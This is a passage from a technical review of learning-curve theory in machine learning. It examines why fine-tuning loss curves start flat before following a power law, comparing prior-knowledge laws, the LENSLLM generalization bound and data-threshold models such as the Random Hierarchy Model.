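| GPT-2 | 0.062, 0.064, 0.054, 0.055 |

In two of the three families, the prior-knowledge term matters least for the models that should have the most prior knowledge. Poor training of the largest OPT model may explain part of this pattern, but the trend is clear even without that model.

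Changes in the other constants could reconcile the law with the observed order. A stronger model starts at a lower loss, which reduces L0/E, and it may also have a larger β. Both changes bring the inflection closer to n. But the inflection can never come before n, so these changes can offset only a limited amount of extra knowledge. In the worked example, they could do so only if the stronger model's stock were less than three times the weaker model's.

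Harder tasks are easier to reconcile, because Lin and colleagues read β as a measure of learning difficulty. If a harder task halves n to 800 and lowers β to 0.25 while L0/E stays at 3, the inflection moves from 4,800 examples to 800 × 9, or 7,200. Slower learning causes this delay, since halving n alone would move the inflection earlier.

The results of Qin and colleagues allow a more direct check. Their paper lists the accuracies their fitted law predicts for the 3B and 8B models at six dataset sizes from 10 billion to 4 trillion tokens. It also gives B/D_l for the largest model, 56.3, and says that the two models have the same β. Working backwards from these numbers gives a β of about 0.51 and the following approximate values.

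| Recovered from the fitted law | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting error rate | 90% | 73% |
| Floor | 14% | 16% |
| Equivalent pre-learned data, n | 1.6 billion tokens | 0.6 billion tokens |
| Inflection | 10 billion tokens | 2.5 billion tokens |

The stronger model's curve does bend earlier, but mainly because its n is smaller. If n measured how much mathematics a model learned in pre-training, the 8B model would have learned little more than a third as much as the 3B model, even though it started with a much lower error rate. More plausibly, n measures how much data a model needs to halve its reducible error, and the 8B model learns faster. D_l therefore reflects both prior knowledge and speed of learning.

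These values are estimates. The recovered curves are about two percentage points above the measured error rates at 4.5 billion tokens, and the 3B model's inflection is beyond the measured range. The difference in n is too large to be explained by rounding in the published predictions, but it depends on the fitted law being right.

### Varying the relevant pre-training data

A direct test would vary the model's prior knowledge. Researchers could pre-train identical models on the same total amount of text, but include a different number of English–Chinese sentence pairs, P, in each corpus. They would then record each model's zero-shot loss and fine-tune the model on datasets of increasing size, starting at ten pairs and retuning the settings at each size.

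If pairs seen in pre-training count the same as pairs seen in fine-tuning, a model with P pairs in its corpus and D pairs for fine-tuning should match one with none in its corpus and P + D for fine-tuning. The curve for the model with no pairs in pre-training would then predict all the others, with no new constants to fit. Ten times as many pairs in the corpus should move the bend to about ten times as many fine-tuning pairs. The curves should converge once D is much larger than P.

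Pre-training might instead multiply the excess loss by a constant factor. In that case, the curves would stay parallel on log-log axes and the bend would not move.

Hernandez and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment to test whether stray Python code in their text corpus explained the transfer they had measured. The zero-shot loss of their larger models matched that of models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to about 0.3 per cent of the corpus. They added that much Python to pre-training, expecting the effective data to double if stray code explained the original effect. It rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the original effect was real transfer from text.

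The result is also evidence against a simple stock. Adding an equal amount of Python should double such a stock, whether the original came from stray code or from transfer, but the measured factor was 4.5. The rectified law raises stocks to the power β before adding them, so two equal stocks combine to 2^(1/β) times one of them. This is 4 at β = 0.5 and about 7 at β = 0.35, so the measurement is consistent with the law. However, it is only one measurement, and the extra Python was part of pre-training, not fine-tuning.

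Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied the amount of pre-training more systematically. The experiments used 15 checkpoints, saved during the pre-training of one language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on 15 sizes of each of five datasets. With p for the number of pre-training steps, the fitted law was

L = (A·p^(−γ) + G) · D^(−β) + E.

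The constant G is the "transfer gap", the part of the multiplier that would remain after unlimited pre-training. In the fit for recent mathematics papers, increasing pre-training from 1,000 to 143,000 steps divides the excess loss by about nine at every fine-tuning size. Pre-training here acts as a multiplier and does not delay the power law.

Like the vanilla law, this formula cannot start flat, and its curves are parallel by construction. Barnett chose it after comparing several forms on runs outside the fitted range, and thinks it highly plausible that other forms would predict better. Refitting the same losses with a D_l term would be a useful test, although the checkpoints differ in all their training, not just the relevant part. The gap was larger for company emails that the model had seen in pre-training (0.60) than for the new mathematics papers (0.17), so G does not simply measure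 missing knowledge.

The evidence from chemistry is mixed. *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields* (2025) describes models pre-trained on labels from an approximate quantum-chemistry method and fine-tuned on labels from a more accurate one. For a given number of accurate labels, plotting the error after fine-tuning against the error before it gave a straight line on log-log axes, and the slope appeared to be the same for every number of labels. An improvement in pre-training that halves the final error with 1,000 labels should therefore also halve it with 100,000, as expected if pre-training acts as a multiplier.

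Here, pre-training looks more like a fixed stock of extra data, which helps less as task data accumulates. Compared with training from scratch, pre-training on 174,000 structures cut the error by 92 per cent with 1,000 accurate labels, but by only 70 per cent with 100,000.

Yang and colleagues also varied the amount of pre-training for their image classifiers, but their fits are too unstable to help. On CIFAR-10, the exponent for pre-training data was 10.1, which would mean doubling the data shrinks its contribution to the error about a thousandfold.

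In particle physics, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) varied the relevance of the pre-training data while keeping its amount fixed, in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*. They pre-trained networks on about 25.6 million simulated jets, then fine-tuned them to sort jets into ten types. Some networks were pre-trained only on jets from light quarks and gluons. Others were also pre-trained on jets from the decay of hypothetical heavy particles, and these jets resemble more of the ten types.

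Uslu and colleagues measured how quickly the amount of fine-tuning data should grow as a power of the computing budget. The exponent was 0.48 without pre-training, 0.47 with the narrow data and 0.78 with the broadest. In the usual model, where the loss falls as separate powers of model size and dataset size, this exponent is α/(α + β), with α for model size and β for data. A rise to 0.78 means β fell by nearly three quarters relative to α. If α stayed the same, more relevant pre-training lowered β, whereas an earlier transition would require a higher β.

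Both exponents may have changed, and the usual model fitted the losses poorly. The study also could not have shown a flat start, because Uslu and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 fine-tuning steps, or 640,000 jets. They suggest varying the amount of pre-training next. The theory is also unsettled. Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026) write in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* that earlier work on regression did not establish when transfer improves the rate of learning itself.

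## Explanation two: a generalization bound with two terms

The prior-knowledge account describes a flat start but does not derive one. In *LENSLLM*, Zeng and colleagues try to derive both phases from a theoretical upper bound on the test loss. The bound has two terms that shrink at different rates as data is added, and they assign one to the pre-power phase and the other to the power phase. But the curve for the sum of two such terms always gets shallower with more data, so it cannot start flat. The formula they fit to measured losses does start flat, but it does not follow from the bound.

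### Noise, curvature and the bound

A generalization bound limits how far a model's test loss can exceed its training loss. Zeng and colleagues start from a bound that Ju, Li and Zhang (2022) proved for fine-tuned feed-forward networks in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*. The proof uses the PAC-Bayesian method (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

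The method adds random noise to a network's weights and compares the cloud of noisy models around the pre-trained weights with the cloud around the fine-tuned weights. The bound includes a penalty that is proportional to 1/D and grows with the distance between the clouds relative to their width. Wider clouds reduce the penalty, but the extra noise raises the loss by an amount that depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights.

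A model with a single weight shows how the terms arise. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weight by a distance v, the loss has curvature H, and the noise has variance s. Leaving out constants, the two costs add up to

s·H + v²/(s·D).

The best choice of noise is s = v/√(H·D), which makes the total 2·√(v²H)/√D. Estimating the effect of the noise from the curvature introduces an error proportional to s^(3/2). Since s shrinks as D^(−1/2), this error shrinks as D^(−3/4).

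For a network with many layers, the bound is

test loss ≤ (1 + ε)·training loss + (1 + ε)·√C·(Σ√h_i)/√D + O(D^(−3/4)).

Here ε is a small constant, C is the largest value the loss can take, and h_i corresponds to v²H for layer i. The last term is the approximation error.

### From one bound to two phases

Zeng and colleagues extend the bound to transformers, then assume that h_i shrinks with the amount of fine-tuning data, so that h_i ≤ C2·D^(−β2). The square root halves the exponent, and dividing by √D adds another half. This gives

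test loss ≤ (1 + ε)·training loss + C3·D^(−β3) + O(D^(−3/4)), with β3 = (β2 + 1)/2.

In their reading, the D^(−3/4) term dominates in the pre-power phase, when curvature is high and the model improves slowly. As D grows, the C3 term comes to dominate and the power phase begins. This order requires D^(−3/4) to shrink faster than D^(−β3), so β2 must be less than 1/2.

This reading conflicts with how Ju and colleagues define the O() term. In their definition, O(D^(−3/4)) limits the size of a quantity only once D is large enough, so it gives no information about small datasets, where the pre-power phase occurs.

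### Why the sum cannot start flat

On log-log axes, the slope of a sum of two power laws is an average of their slopes, weighted by each term's share of the total. The faster-shrinking term has its largest share when D is small, so the curve starts steep and gets shallower.

With β2 = 0, for example, the two terms could be 100·D^(−3/4) and 10·D^(−1/2), which are equal at 10,000 examples. The slope of their sum is −0.69 at 100 examples, −0.63 at 10,000 and −0.56 at one million. If β2 is above 1/2, the second term is the steeper one, but the curve still gets shallower as D grows.

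Neither phase would be flat. An eightfold increase in data shrinks a D^(−3/4) term by 79 per cent. In the 24 of Lin and colleagues' fine-tuning curves that clearly start flat, the first eightfold increase lowered the loss by only 5 to 11 per cent. Also, in a plain-language summary of *LENSLLM*, Zeng and colleagues describe a slow early stage followed by a faster one, but their two terms give the reverse order.

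The result holds for any number of terms. Agrawal, Diamond and Boyd (2018) call a function log-log convex if it curves upward on log-log axes, and they show in *Disciplined Geometric Programming* that every sum of power laws with positive coefficients has this property. A positive constant is a power law with an exponent of zero, so the result still holds when a floor is added.

This property also provides a test that needs no curve fitting. *A tutorial on geometric programming* (Boyd, Kim and colleagues, 2007) states it in terms of geometric means. For a learning curve, the loss at the geometric mean of two dataset sizes cannot exceed the geometric mean of the two losses. Lin and colleagues measured the loss at dataset sizes of 200, 12,800 and 819,200, and 12,800 is the geometric mean of the other two.

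| Curve | Loss at 200 | Loss at 819,200 | Highest loss allowed at 12,800 | Measured loss at 12,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMini-GPT-1.5B, WMT19 | 2.710 | 0.913 | 1.573 | 2.327 |
| GPT-2, Gigaword | 2.691 | 1.508 | 2.014 | 2.099 |
| switch-base-8, Gigaword | 2.672 | 1.206 | 1.795 | 1.726 |

The translation curve, which starts flat, is 48 per cent above the limit. No sum of falling power laws can pass through its three points. GPT-2's curve, which bends slightly, is 4 per cent above the limit, and only the curve that gets shallower from the start is below it.

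These measurements don't disprove the bound, because a true upper limit need not have the same shape as the loss beneath it. Ju and colleagues calculated their bound for four fine-tuning tasks and got values from 2.26 to 9.71. These are far tighter than earlier bounds, some of which exceeded 10^69, but still too loose to constrain the shape of the loss curve much. On MRPC, where a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, the bound was 3.83, while guessing gives a cross-entropy of 0.69.

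The training loss also appears in the bound, and the theory does not predict how it changes with D. If a model barely moves from its pre-trained weights, v and h_i are close to zero, and the training and test losses both stay near the zero-shot loss. The flat start would then come from the training-loss term, not from either of the terms that Zeng and colleagues link to the phases.

Their assumption that the loss never exceeds C could give a bound with the right shape, because the smaller of C and a falling power law is flat at first and then falls. But this is another version of the argument from a finite starting loss. The corner would be where the power law drops below C, which could be far from the point where the model starts to improve.

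### Does curvature shrink with more data?

The assumption about h_i also has problems. Zeng and colleagues argue that the trace of the Hessian, a measure of total curvature, shrinks faster than 1/D. But the Hessian of the training loss is an average over the training examples, and an average does not generally shrink as more examples are added. Ju and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the Hessian approaches its average over the whole data distribution.

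The mistake comes from using the variance of the wrong gradient. For some models at their best fit, the curvature equals the variance of the gradient across examples. Zeng and colleagues instead use the variance of the gradient averaged over the dataset, and that variance is D times smaller.

Estimating the mean of a bell curve with variance 1 shows the difference. The loss (x − θ)²/2 has curvature 1 for every example, so the curvature is also 1 for a dataset of any size. The gradient has variance 1 across individual examples, but its average over D examples has variance 1/D.

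Taken at face value, their argument also gives an exponent that contradicts their interpretation. They conclude that the trace shrinks as D^(−β1), where β1 = α + 1 and α is the positive rate at which the gradient variance falls. If h_i shrinks at the same rate, β2 and β3 are both greater than 1. The C3 term would then dominate at small D and the D^(−3/4) term at large D, the opposite of what they describe. They allow β2 to be smaller than β1, which is valid for an upper bound, but the order of the two phases would then depend on how loose a bound they chose. Their appendix also ends with D^(−β2) where the main text has D^(−β3), although only D^(−β3) follows from the preceding steps.

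Shrinking curvature would also change the other term, because the D^(−3/4) rate assumes that H stays fixed as D grows. In the one-weight example, if H falls as D^(−β2), the best amount of noise increases and the approximation error shrinks only as D^(−3(1−β2)/4). With β2 = 0.4, that is D^(−0.45), slower than the main term's D^(−0.7). Using less noise would restore the error's faster rate but weaken the main term.

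Curvature might still fall with more data for other reasons, for instance if the fine-tuned model becomes confident and correct on almost every example. Measuring h_i at each dataset size would show whether it does, but Zeng and colleagues don't report this. Ju and colleagues found that their curvature measure correlated closely with actual gaps between training and test loss, but they compared seven fine-tuning methods, not datasets of different sizes.

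These problems do not seem to have led to a published correction or reply. The preprint of *LENSLLM* has three versions, all from May 2025, with no erratum or withdrawal. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper and made the reviews of that year's accepted papers public, so readers can check whether the referees raised any of these points.

### The formula fitted to the data

For their predictions, Zeng and colleagues use a different formula:

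L(D) = B/(F(Θ, t) + D^β) + E.

This is the rectified law with F in place of D_l. Although it is called "Hessian-aware", it contains no h_i, no β2 and no exponent of 3/4. When F is constant, the excess loss starts flat and gets steeper, as it does under the rectified law, whereas the bound bends the other way. A good fit therefore supports a curve that the two terms of the bound cannot produce.

F comes from the neural tangent kernel, Θ. For two inputs, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In very wide networks, the kernel stays almost constant during training, and the errors on the training examples decay exponentially at rates that depend on it. Zeng and colleagues define

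F(Θ, t) = ‖e^(−ηΘt)·(f0(X) − y)‖²,

where f0(X) is the pre-trained model's output, y is the correct output, η is the learning rate and t is the number of training steps. F is thus the squared error that remains after t steps.

This makes F an odd replacement for prior knowledge. In the rectified law, a larger D_l lowers the starting loss if the other constants stay the same. But F is larger when the pre-trained model makes larger errors, so the formula predicts a lower starting loss for a worse model. For a model that already makes no errors, F is zero and the predicted starting loss is infinite. Fitting B separately for each model can hide this problem.

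Whether t gives the formula extra freedom depends on how Zeng and colleagues fitted it, and their description leaves room for two readings:

- If the kernel and t are the same for the whole curve, F is a single number, and choosing t only sets its value. Both formulas then have four constants to fit, and every curve the new formula can draw is also a rectified-law curve. It could not fit the same points more closely, although limits on F might help it extrapolate.
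- If the kernel or t changes with dataset size, F can differ at every point. When t is the number of steps a run actually took, the formula receives information that the rectified law lacks. When t is fitted separately at each size, F can absorb almost any deviation from a smooth curve.

The paper supports parts of both. Its fitting objective has one t per model, but the selection algorithm takes a new kernel and number of steps from each training run. Zeng and colleagues also describe fixing t for each dataset size in a first stage of fitting, then optimizing it jointly with the other constants.

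### Results on 14 models

Zeng and colleagues tested the formula on 14 models from families such as OPT, T5 and BART. They fine-tuned the models on FLAN, Gigaword and Wikitext (a collection of Wikipedia articles), using 200 to 1,638,400 training examples. For each model, they compared predicted test losses with measured ones.

The new formula had root-mean-square errors of 0.017 to 0.036, compared with 0.087 to 0.150 for the rectified law. The errors in the table are averages over the 14 models. The paper also used the predictions to choose which model to fine-tune, and calculated the correlation between the selection scores and the models' actual performance.

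| Dataset | Error, *LENSLLM* | Error, rectified law | Correlation, *LENSLLM* | Correlation, rectified law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 0.030 | 0.115 | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| Wikitext | 0.028 | 0.121 | 82.6% | 80.3% |
| Gigaword | 0.028 | 0.114 | 85.8% | 83.5% |

The errors that Zeng and colleagues report for the rectified law are surprisingly high. They are about 20 times the average errors of 0.006 and 0.005 that Lin and colleagues found when they fitted the law to their own FLAN and Gigaword curves. The numbers are not directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues measured errors in the logarithm of the loss on points used for the fit, whereas Zeng and colleagues measured errors in prediction. But such a large difference suggests that Zeng and colleagues either extrapolated from very few points or fitted the law poorly. They do not say which dataset sizes they held out.

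Their plots raise a similar doubt. The paper describes the rectified law's predictions as fluctuating and oscillating, but with one set of constants the law is a smooth curve that only falls. The plotted predictions must therefore come from several fits, or from something other than the law Lin and colleagues defined.

The improvement in choosing models is much smaller. Cutting the prediction error to about a quarter raised the correlations by only two or three percentage points. With 14 models, a correlation of 78 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 43 to 93 per cent. Both methods ranked the same models, so the difference between them is less uncertain than this interval suggests, but one or two models could account for it. The method may still be useful, because training on progressively smaller subsets used 77 to 89 per cent less computation than fine-tuning every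 model on the full dataset, and that saving does not depend on the bound.

The kernel could be more useful as an independent measure of what a model has learned before fine-tuning, which the rectified law lacks. Researchers could calculate it from the pre-trained model and a sample of task data, without using the learning curve, and then test whether it predicts where the curve bends. If they fit t to the same curve, the measure is no longer independent.

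## Explanation three: some structure cannot be learned below a threshold of data

Another group of theories attributes the flat region to the task rather than to properties of the model such as prior knowledge and curvature. Some patterns may be too rare, too symmetric or too deeply nested to learn from a few examples. Unlike the argument from a finite starting loss, these theories predict where the flat region ends. Most of them describe models trained from scratch on artificial data, so they apply more directly to plateaus at chance level than to fine-tuning curves.

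### Patterns a model has yet to see

The simplest version comes from Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, which studies a learner that only memorizes. Each example shows one feature, such as a word, together with its label. The learner stores the pair and gets that feature right from then on, so it makes mistakes only on features it has never seen. If feature k makes up a share p_k of the data, the expected error after D examples is

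error(D) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D.

The shape of this curve depends entirely on the frequencies. With 1,000 equally common features, the error is 99 per cent after 10 examples, 90 per cent after 100, 37 per cent after 1,000 and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000. On log-log axes, this curve starts flat and then falls more and more steeply, with no straight stretch.

A power law requires features with very different frequencies. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^(−α). For α above 1, Hutter finds that the error falls as D^(−(α−1)/α), where D is the dataset size. At any D, the model is learning features whose frequency is about 1/D, and rarer ones always remain. The exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues measured would correspond to values of α between about 1.08 and 1.54.

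Novikov derives the same error formula from a control-theory model of how people and machines gain experience, and concludes that a learning curve reflects the environment more than the learner. In one variant of the model, learning starts slowly because a learner's chance of mastering a new situation grows in proportion to what it already knows. If all situations are equally common, this variant produces an S-shaped logistic curve. But error on this curve also falls exponentially at the end, so a slow start followed by a power law still requires some situations to be more common than others.

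### When one occurrence is not enough

Under Hutter's rule, the learner learns something from the first example. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, consider a stricter rule, in which the model learns a pattern only after seeing it m times. They assume that a task consists of independent patterns with Zipf frequencies, and that the excess loss is the total frequency of the patterns the model has not learned. They prove that the final exponent is still (α−1)/α for any m.

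The threshold m changes the start of the curve. The most common pattern, which makes up a share p_1 of the data, takes about m/p_1 examples to appear m times, and the model learns almost nothing before then. With α = 2, this share is 61 per cent, so for m = 50 the flat part should end at about 82 examples. The table shows the share of the initial excess loss that remains.

| Training examples D | m = 1 | m = 50 |
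|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.089 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.049 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0069 | 0.055 |
| 100,000 | 0.0022 | 0.017 |

From 1,000 examples on, both curves have a slope very close to −1/2, but the model that needs 50 occurrences takes about 63 times as much data to reach the same loss. With 10,000 examples, it has learned roughly the 11 most common patterns, compared with 78 when one occurrence is enough.

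The bend for m = 50 is abrupt. The loss falls from 0.97 at 70 examples to 0.40 at 100, a slope of about −2.5, five times as steep as the final power law. It then stays level until the second most common pattern reaches its threshold at about 330 examples. A rectified law with the same final exponent bends far more gradually.

This sharpness depends on m and on how much of the loss depends on the most common pattern. A larger m makes the drop sharper because larger counts fluctuate less relative to their size. For a single rare pattern, the chance that the model has still not learned it drops from 90 to 10 per cent over a 22-fold increase in data when m = 1, but over only a 1.4-fold increase when m = 50. At the values of α that match real exponents, between 7 and 40 per cent of the loss depends on the most common pattern, so the steps would be smaller than in the example and the curve would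 look smoother.

The location of the bend is easier to predict. It is proportional to m and inversely proportional to the frequency of the most common pattern. However, Zou and colleagues treat m as a free parameter, so the model predicts a location only if researchers can estimate m separately. Hutter presents the one-occurrence version as a toy model and doubts its relevance to real data.

For this explanation to fit ImageNet, the patterns would have to be finer than its 1,000 classes, such as particular breeds, poses or backgrounds, and differ widely in frequency. The classes themselves are about equally common in the training subsets, so if a network needed about 25 images of each, it would learn them all at about the same dataset size and the error would drop sharply. In earlier experiments, Hestness and colleagues instead measured a power law above 25 images per class.

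The fine-tuning curves of Lin and colleagues do not fit a hard threshold either. GPT-2's loss on instructions was already falling measurably between 200 and 400 examples. If every pattern required 50 occurrences, the loss would not move measurably at the smallest dataset sizes. A mixture of patterns, some needing one example and others needing many, could produce a slow early decline.

### Learning many unknowns at once

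A model may also fail at first because it can learn little about any single unknown until it has enough examples to determine all of them together. Physicists have studied this case since the 1980s with methods from statistical mechanics. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treats training as a random process that favours networks with low training error, with a "temperature" that sets the amount of randomness.

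The usual set-up has a teacher with n hidden weights and a student that must work out those weights from D labelled examples. The teacher labels each random input by using the weights to compute a weighted sum of the input's components, then turning the sum into a label. Theorists let D and n grow together at a fixed ratio D/n. In this limit, the average error becomes a definite function of the ratio, and that function can have a jump or a kink, which is a phase transition in the strict sense.

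Whether a transition occurs depends on the details of the teacher. According to *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, networks with continuous weights learn gradually, and their error eventually follows an inverse power law. When the weights can take only discrete values, learning can be sudden. In one low-temperature example, the network jumps from poor to good generalization. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues later used these ideas in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* to derive rigorous bounds that can reproduce both sudden transitions and power laws. In many cases, these bounds are considerably tighter than those of classical learning theory.

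Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved formulas for the lowest error any method can reach, some of which physicists had conjectured decades earlier. They compared this optimum with the error of GAMP, an efficient message-passing algorithm tailored to the problem. The table gives their thresholds as ratios of examples to weights.

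| How the teacher makes labels | Weights | Best possible learner | GAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum (perceptron) | +1 or −1 | Gradual, then a jump to zero error at 1.249 | Reaches zero error at 1.493 |
| Sign of the sum (perceptron) | Gaussian, some of them zero | Gradual throughout | Same as the optimum |
| Whether the sum is far from zero ("symmetric door") | +1 or −1 | At chance up to 1, then zero error | At chance up to 1.36, zero error from 1.566 |
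| Size of the sum without its sign | Gaussian, none of them zero | Recovers the weights above 1 | No better than guessing up to 0.5, recovers the weights above 1.128 |

With 1,000 weights, for example, a student of the symmetric door learns nothing useful from 900 examples. The best possible student makes almost no errors once it has slightly more than 1,000 examples, while GAMP needs about 1,566.

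### Why symmetry produces a plateau

The symmetric door shows how a task can keep a learner at chance. The teacher gives one label when the weighted sum is close to zero and the other label when it is large in either direction. Changing the sign of every weight changes the sign of the sum but leaves every label the same, so a set of weights and its negative fit the labels equally well.

The crude rule that worked for the linear classifier in 100 dimensions, multiplying each input by its label and adding the results, fails for the symmetric door. It works for a perceptron because inputs on one side of the dividing plane share a label, so their contributions build up in the direction of the hidden weights. In the symmetric door, inputs on opposite sides share a label, and their contributions cancel on average, however many examples there are. A successful learner has to compare how inputs vary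 together, which is a weaker signal.

Even the best learner needs at least n examples, because n weights of +1 or −1 contain n bits and each yes-or-no label carries at most one. When the door's width makes both labels equally common, the best learner can identify the rule as soon as it has more than n examples.

Barbier and colleagues give a general condition for GAMP to have such a plateau. The label must depend on the sum but not on its sign, and the weights must average zero. A formula based on the label rule then gives the ratio below which GAMP does no better than guessing. Earlier work calls this kind of plateau "retarded learning". Breaking this sign symmetry can remove the plateau. For example, if the teacher outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, GAMP beats guessing from the lowest ratios.

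These are true thresholds, but the curves do not have the shape that Lin and colleagues describe. A jump to zero error is a vertical drop on log-log axes, with no power law after it. For the perceptron with weights of +1 or −1, error also falls steadily from the start, so there is no plateau at chance before the jump. A flat start followed by a power law would need a transition that leaves some error, which can happen with continuous weights or noisy labels. Barbier and colleagues show that a jump to almost perfect recovery typically requires noise-free labels, which real datasets rarely have.

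The location of the transition also depends on the learner. Between ratios of 1.249 and 1.493, the examples contain enough information to solve the perceptron task, but GAMP cannot solve it. Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that can, and suspect that none exists. General-purpose methods did worse than GAMP. Carefully tuned logistic regression did not reach perfect generalization near GAMP's threshold, and a neural network with two hidden layers learned the symmetric door only approximately, even with much more data and many more training steps.

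These thresholds all apply to random inputs and, except in the comparisons with general-purpose methods, to a learner that knows the form of the rule. In real tasks, the learner rarely knows that form. Seung and colleagues found that when a network cannot represent the target rule exactly, their two approximate theories generally fail to predict the shape of the curve. These results show that a learner can stay at chance on a task until it has enough data, but they don't show that this happens in translation or image classification.

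### Patterns inside patterns

Images and sentences have a structure that random inputs lack. A face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each of these consists of simpler shapes. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, built an artificial task with this structure, called the Random Hierarchy Model.

The model generates each example from its class label downwards. The label expands into a short group of high-level features, each of those expands into a group of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Every symbol can expand in m interchangeable ways, called "synonyms" (m previously counted occurrences). The researchers choose the expansion rules at random, then keep them fixed. A network sees only the lowest-level features and must recover the label from them.

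One of their tasks has eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms per symbol and three levels, with every symbol expanding into a pair. Each input is therefore a string of eight symbols, and there are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A network that had to memorize them would need a large share of that number. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues found that deep networks need only about

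n_c·m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. In this task, that is 8 × 8³, or 4,096.

The networks succeed by discovering synonyms, which are groups of low-level features that stand for the same higher-level feature. Synonyms have the same statistical relationship with the class label. A network that detects this can treat them as equivalent, which shortens the problem by one level. But on a small training set, chance variation in the counts hides the relationship.

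A simplified calculation gives the threshold. With v symbols per level, the frequency of a given group differs between classes by a relative amount of about √(mv/m^L), which is 35 per cent in the example. The relative sampling error with D examples is about √(n_c·m·v/D), which is 100 per cent at 512 examples, 35 per cent at 4,096 and 11 per cent at 41,000. The sampling error equals the difference between classes when D = n_c·m^L, which is also the threshold found in the experiments.

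The resulting learning curve is a sigmoid. The test error stays near chance, falls around the threshold and ends close to zero. The threshold depends much more on the depth of the hierarchy than on the number of classes. One extra level multiplies the threshold by m, so a fourth level would raise it from 4,096 to 32,768, while doubling the number of classes would only double it.

### How much depends on the learner

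The threshold n_c·m^L depends on the learning method. Networks with only two layers had to train on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks also failed when trained in a regime where their internal features barely change. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues show that an explicit clustering step can find the lowest-level synonyms with fewer examples than the threshold by a factor of √n_c, or about 1,450 instead of 4,096 in the example. They leave open whether ordinary deep learning could do as well.

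They also tested whether the networks really use the statistical relationship between features and labels. They rebuilt the task so that every group of low-level features was equally common in every class, which removed that relationship but kept the hierarchy. Deep networks then stayed close to chance in most cases, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least within the artificial task.

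The evidence from real data is much weaker. For CIFAR-10, the standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature. These assumptions give a threshold between about 1,000 and 30,000 images, comparable to what modern networks need. But the range is wide, and the number of levels is a guess.

The tuned networks of Brigato and colleagues were already far above chance with 500 images from a close variant of CIFAR-10, which narrows the range of possible thresholds somewhat. If the threshold were 30,000, the hierarchy model would predict performance near chance at 500 images. A threshold near the lower end of the range fits this result more easily, because the formula gives the point where the error has fallen to a tenth of its chance value, and the error starts to fall before then.

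The sigmoid also doesn't match the shape of most measured curves. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) presents the power law and the drop from guessing to nearly zero error as two separate scenarios. A theory of the flat region before the power law needs to combine them.

### From a sigmoid to a power law

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, combine the hierarchy with Zipf's law. In the original model, all m expansions of a symbol are equally likely. In the new version, the k-th most common expansion at one level of the hierarchy has probability proportional to k^(−α).

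Each expansion rule then has its own threshold. If a rule at the lowest level has probability f_k, the network needs about

v·m^(L−1)/f_k

examples to learn it. To classify an input correctly, the network has to know the rule behind every group of features in it. The error therefore stays near chance until the most common rule passes its threshold, then falls as rarer rules follow.

One experimental setting has two levels, with 25 symbols per level and 25 expansions per symbol. When all the expansions are equally likely, the task has a single threshold at about 15,600 examples. When their frequencies are unequal, with α = 2, there is a sequence of thresholds, and the formula puts the first at about 1,000 examples and the last at about 630,000. This sequence produces the power law, with a predicted error of 61 per cent at 2,000 examples, 28 per cent at 10,000 and 8 per cent at 100,000.

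The exponent is (α−1)/α, as in Hutter's model, and does not depend on the hierarchy. The hierarchy determines the length of the early phase, which is about v·m^(L−1) examples. A third level would make that phase 25 times longer without changing the later slope. When Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart varied the Zipf exponent or the number of rules, the convolutional networks they trained followed these predictions closely.

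The hierarchy theory predicts a flat region at chance level followed by a power law, with separate causes for the length of the flat region and the exponent of the power law. If it is right, two tasks with the same exponent could have flat regions of very different lengths.

But the networks were trained only on synthetic data. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart also made just one level follow Zipf's law, although they expect the same conclusions to hold when every level does. Their trees have a fixed shape, whereas the structure of real sentences and images varies between examples.

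### Why next-token prediction is different

The same artificial grammars give a different result when the network predicts the last symbol of a string instead of its class. A classifier has to learn every level of the hierarchy, but a next-token model can start with the nearest symbols, which already help it predict, and then improve in steps as it learns to use more distant ones.

The size of the steps determines the power law. In the main experiment, with 32 symbols per level and 8 expansions per symbol, each level takes 64 times as much data to learn as the one before and reduces the remaining excess loss to about a quarter. A fourfold reduction for every 64-fold increase in data is a power law with an exponent of 1/3. Here, Zipf's law changes the curve between steps but not the overall exponent, the reverse of the result for classification.

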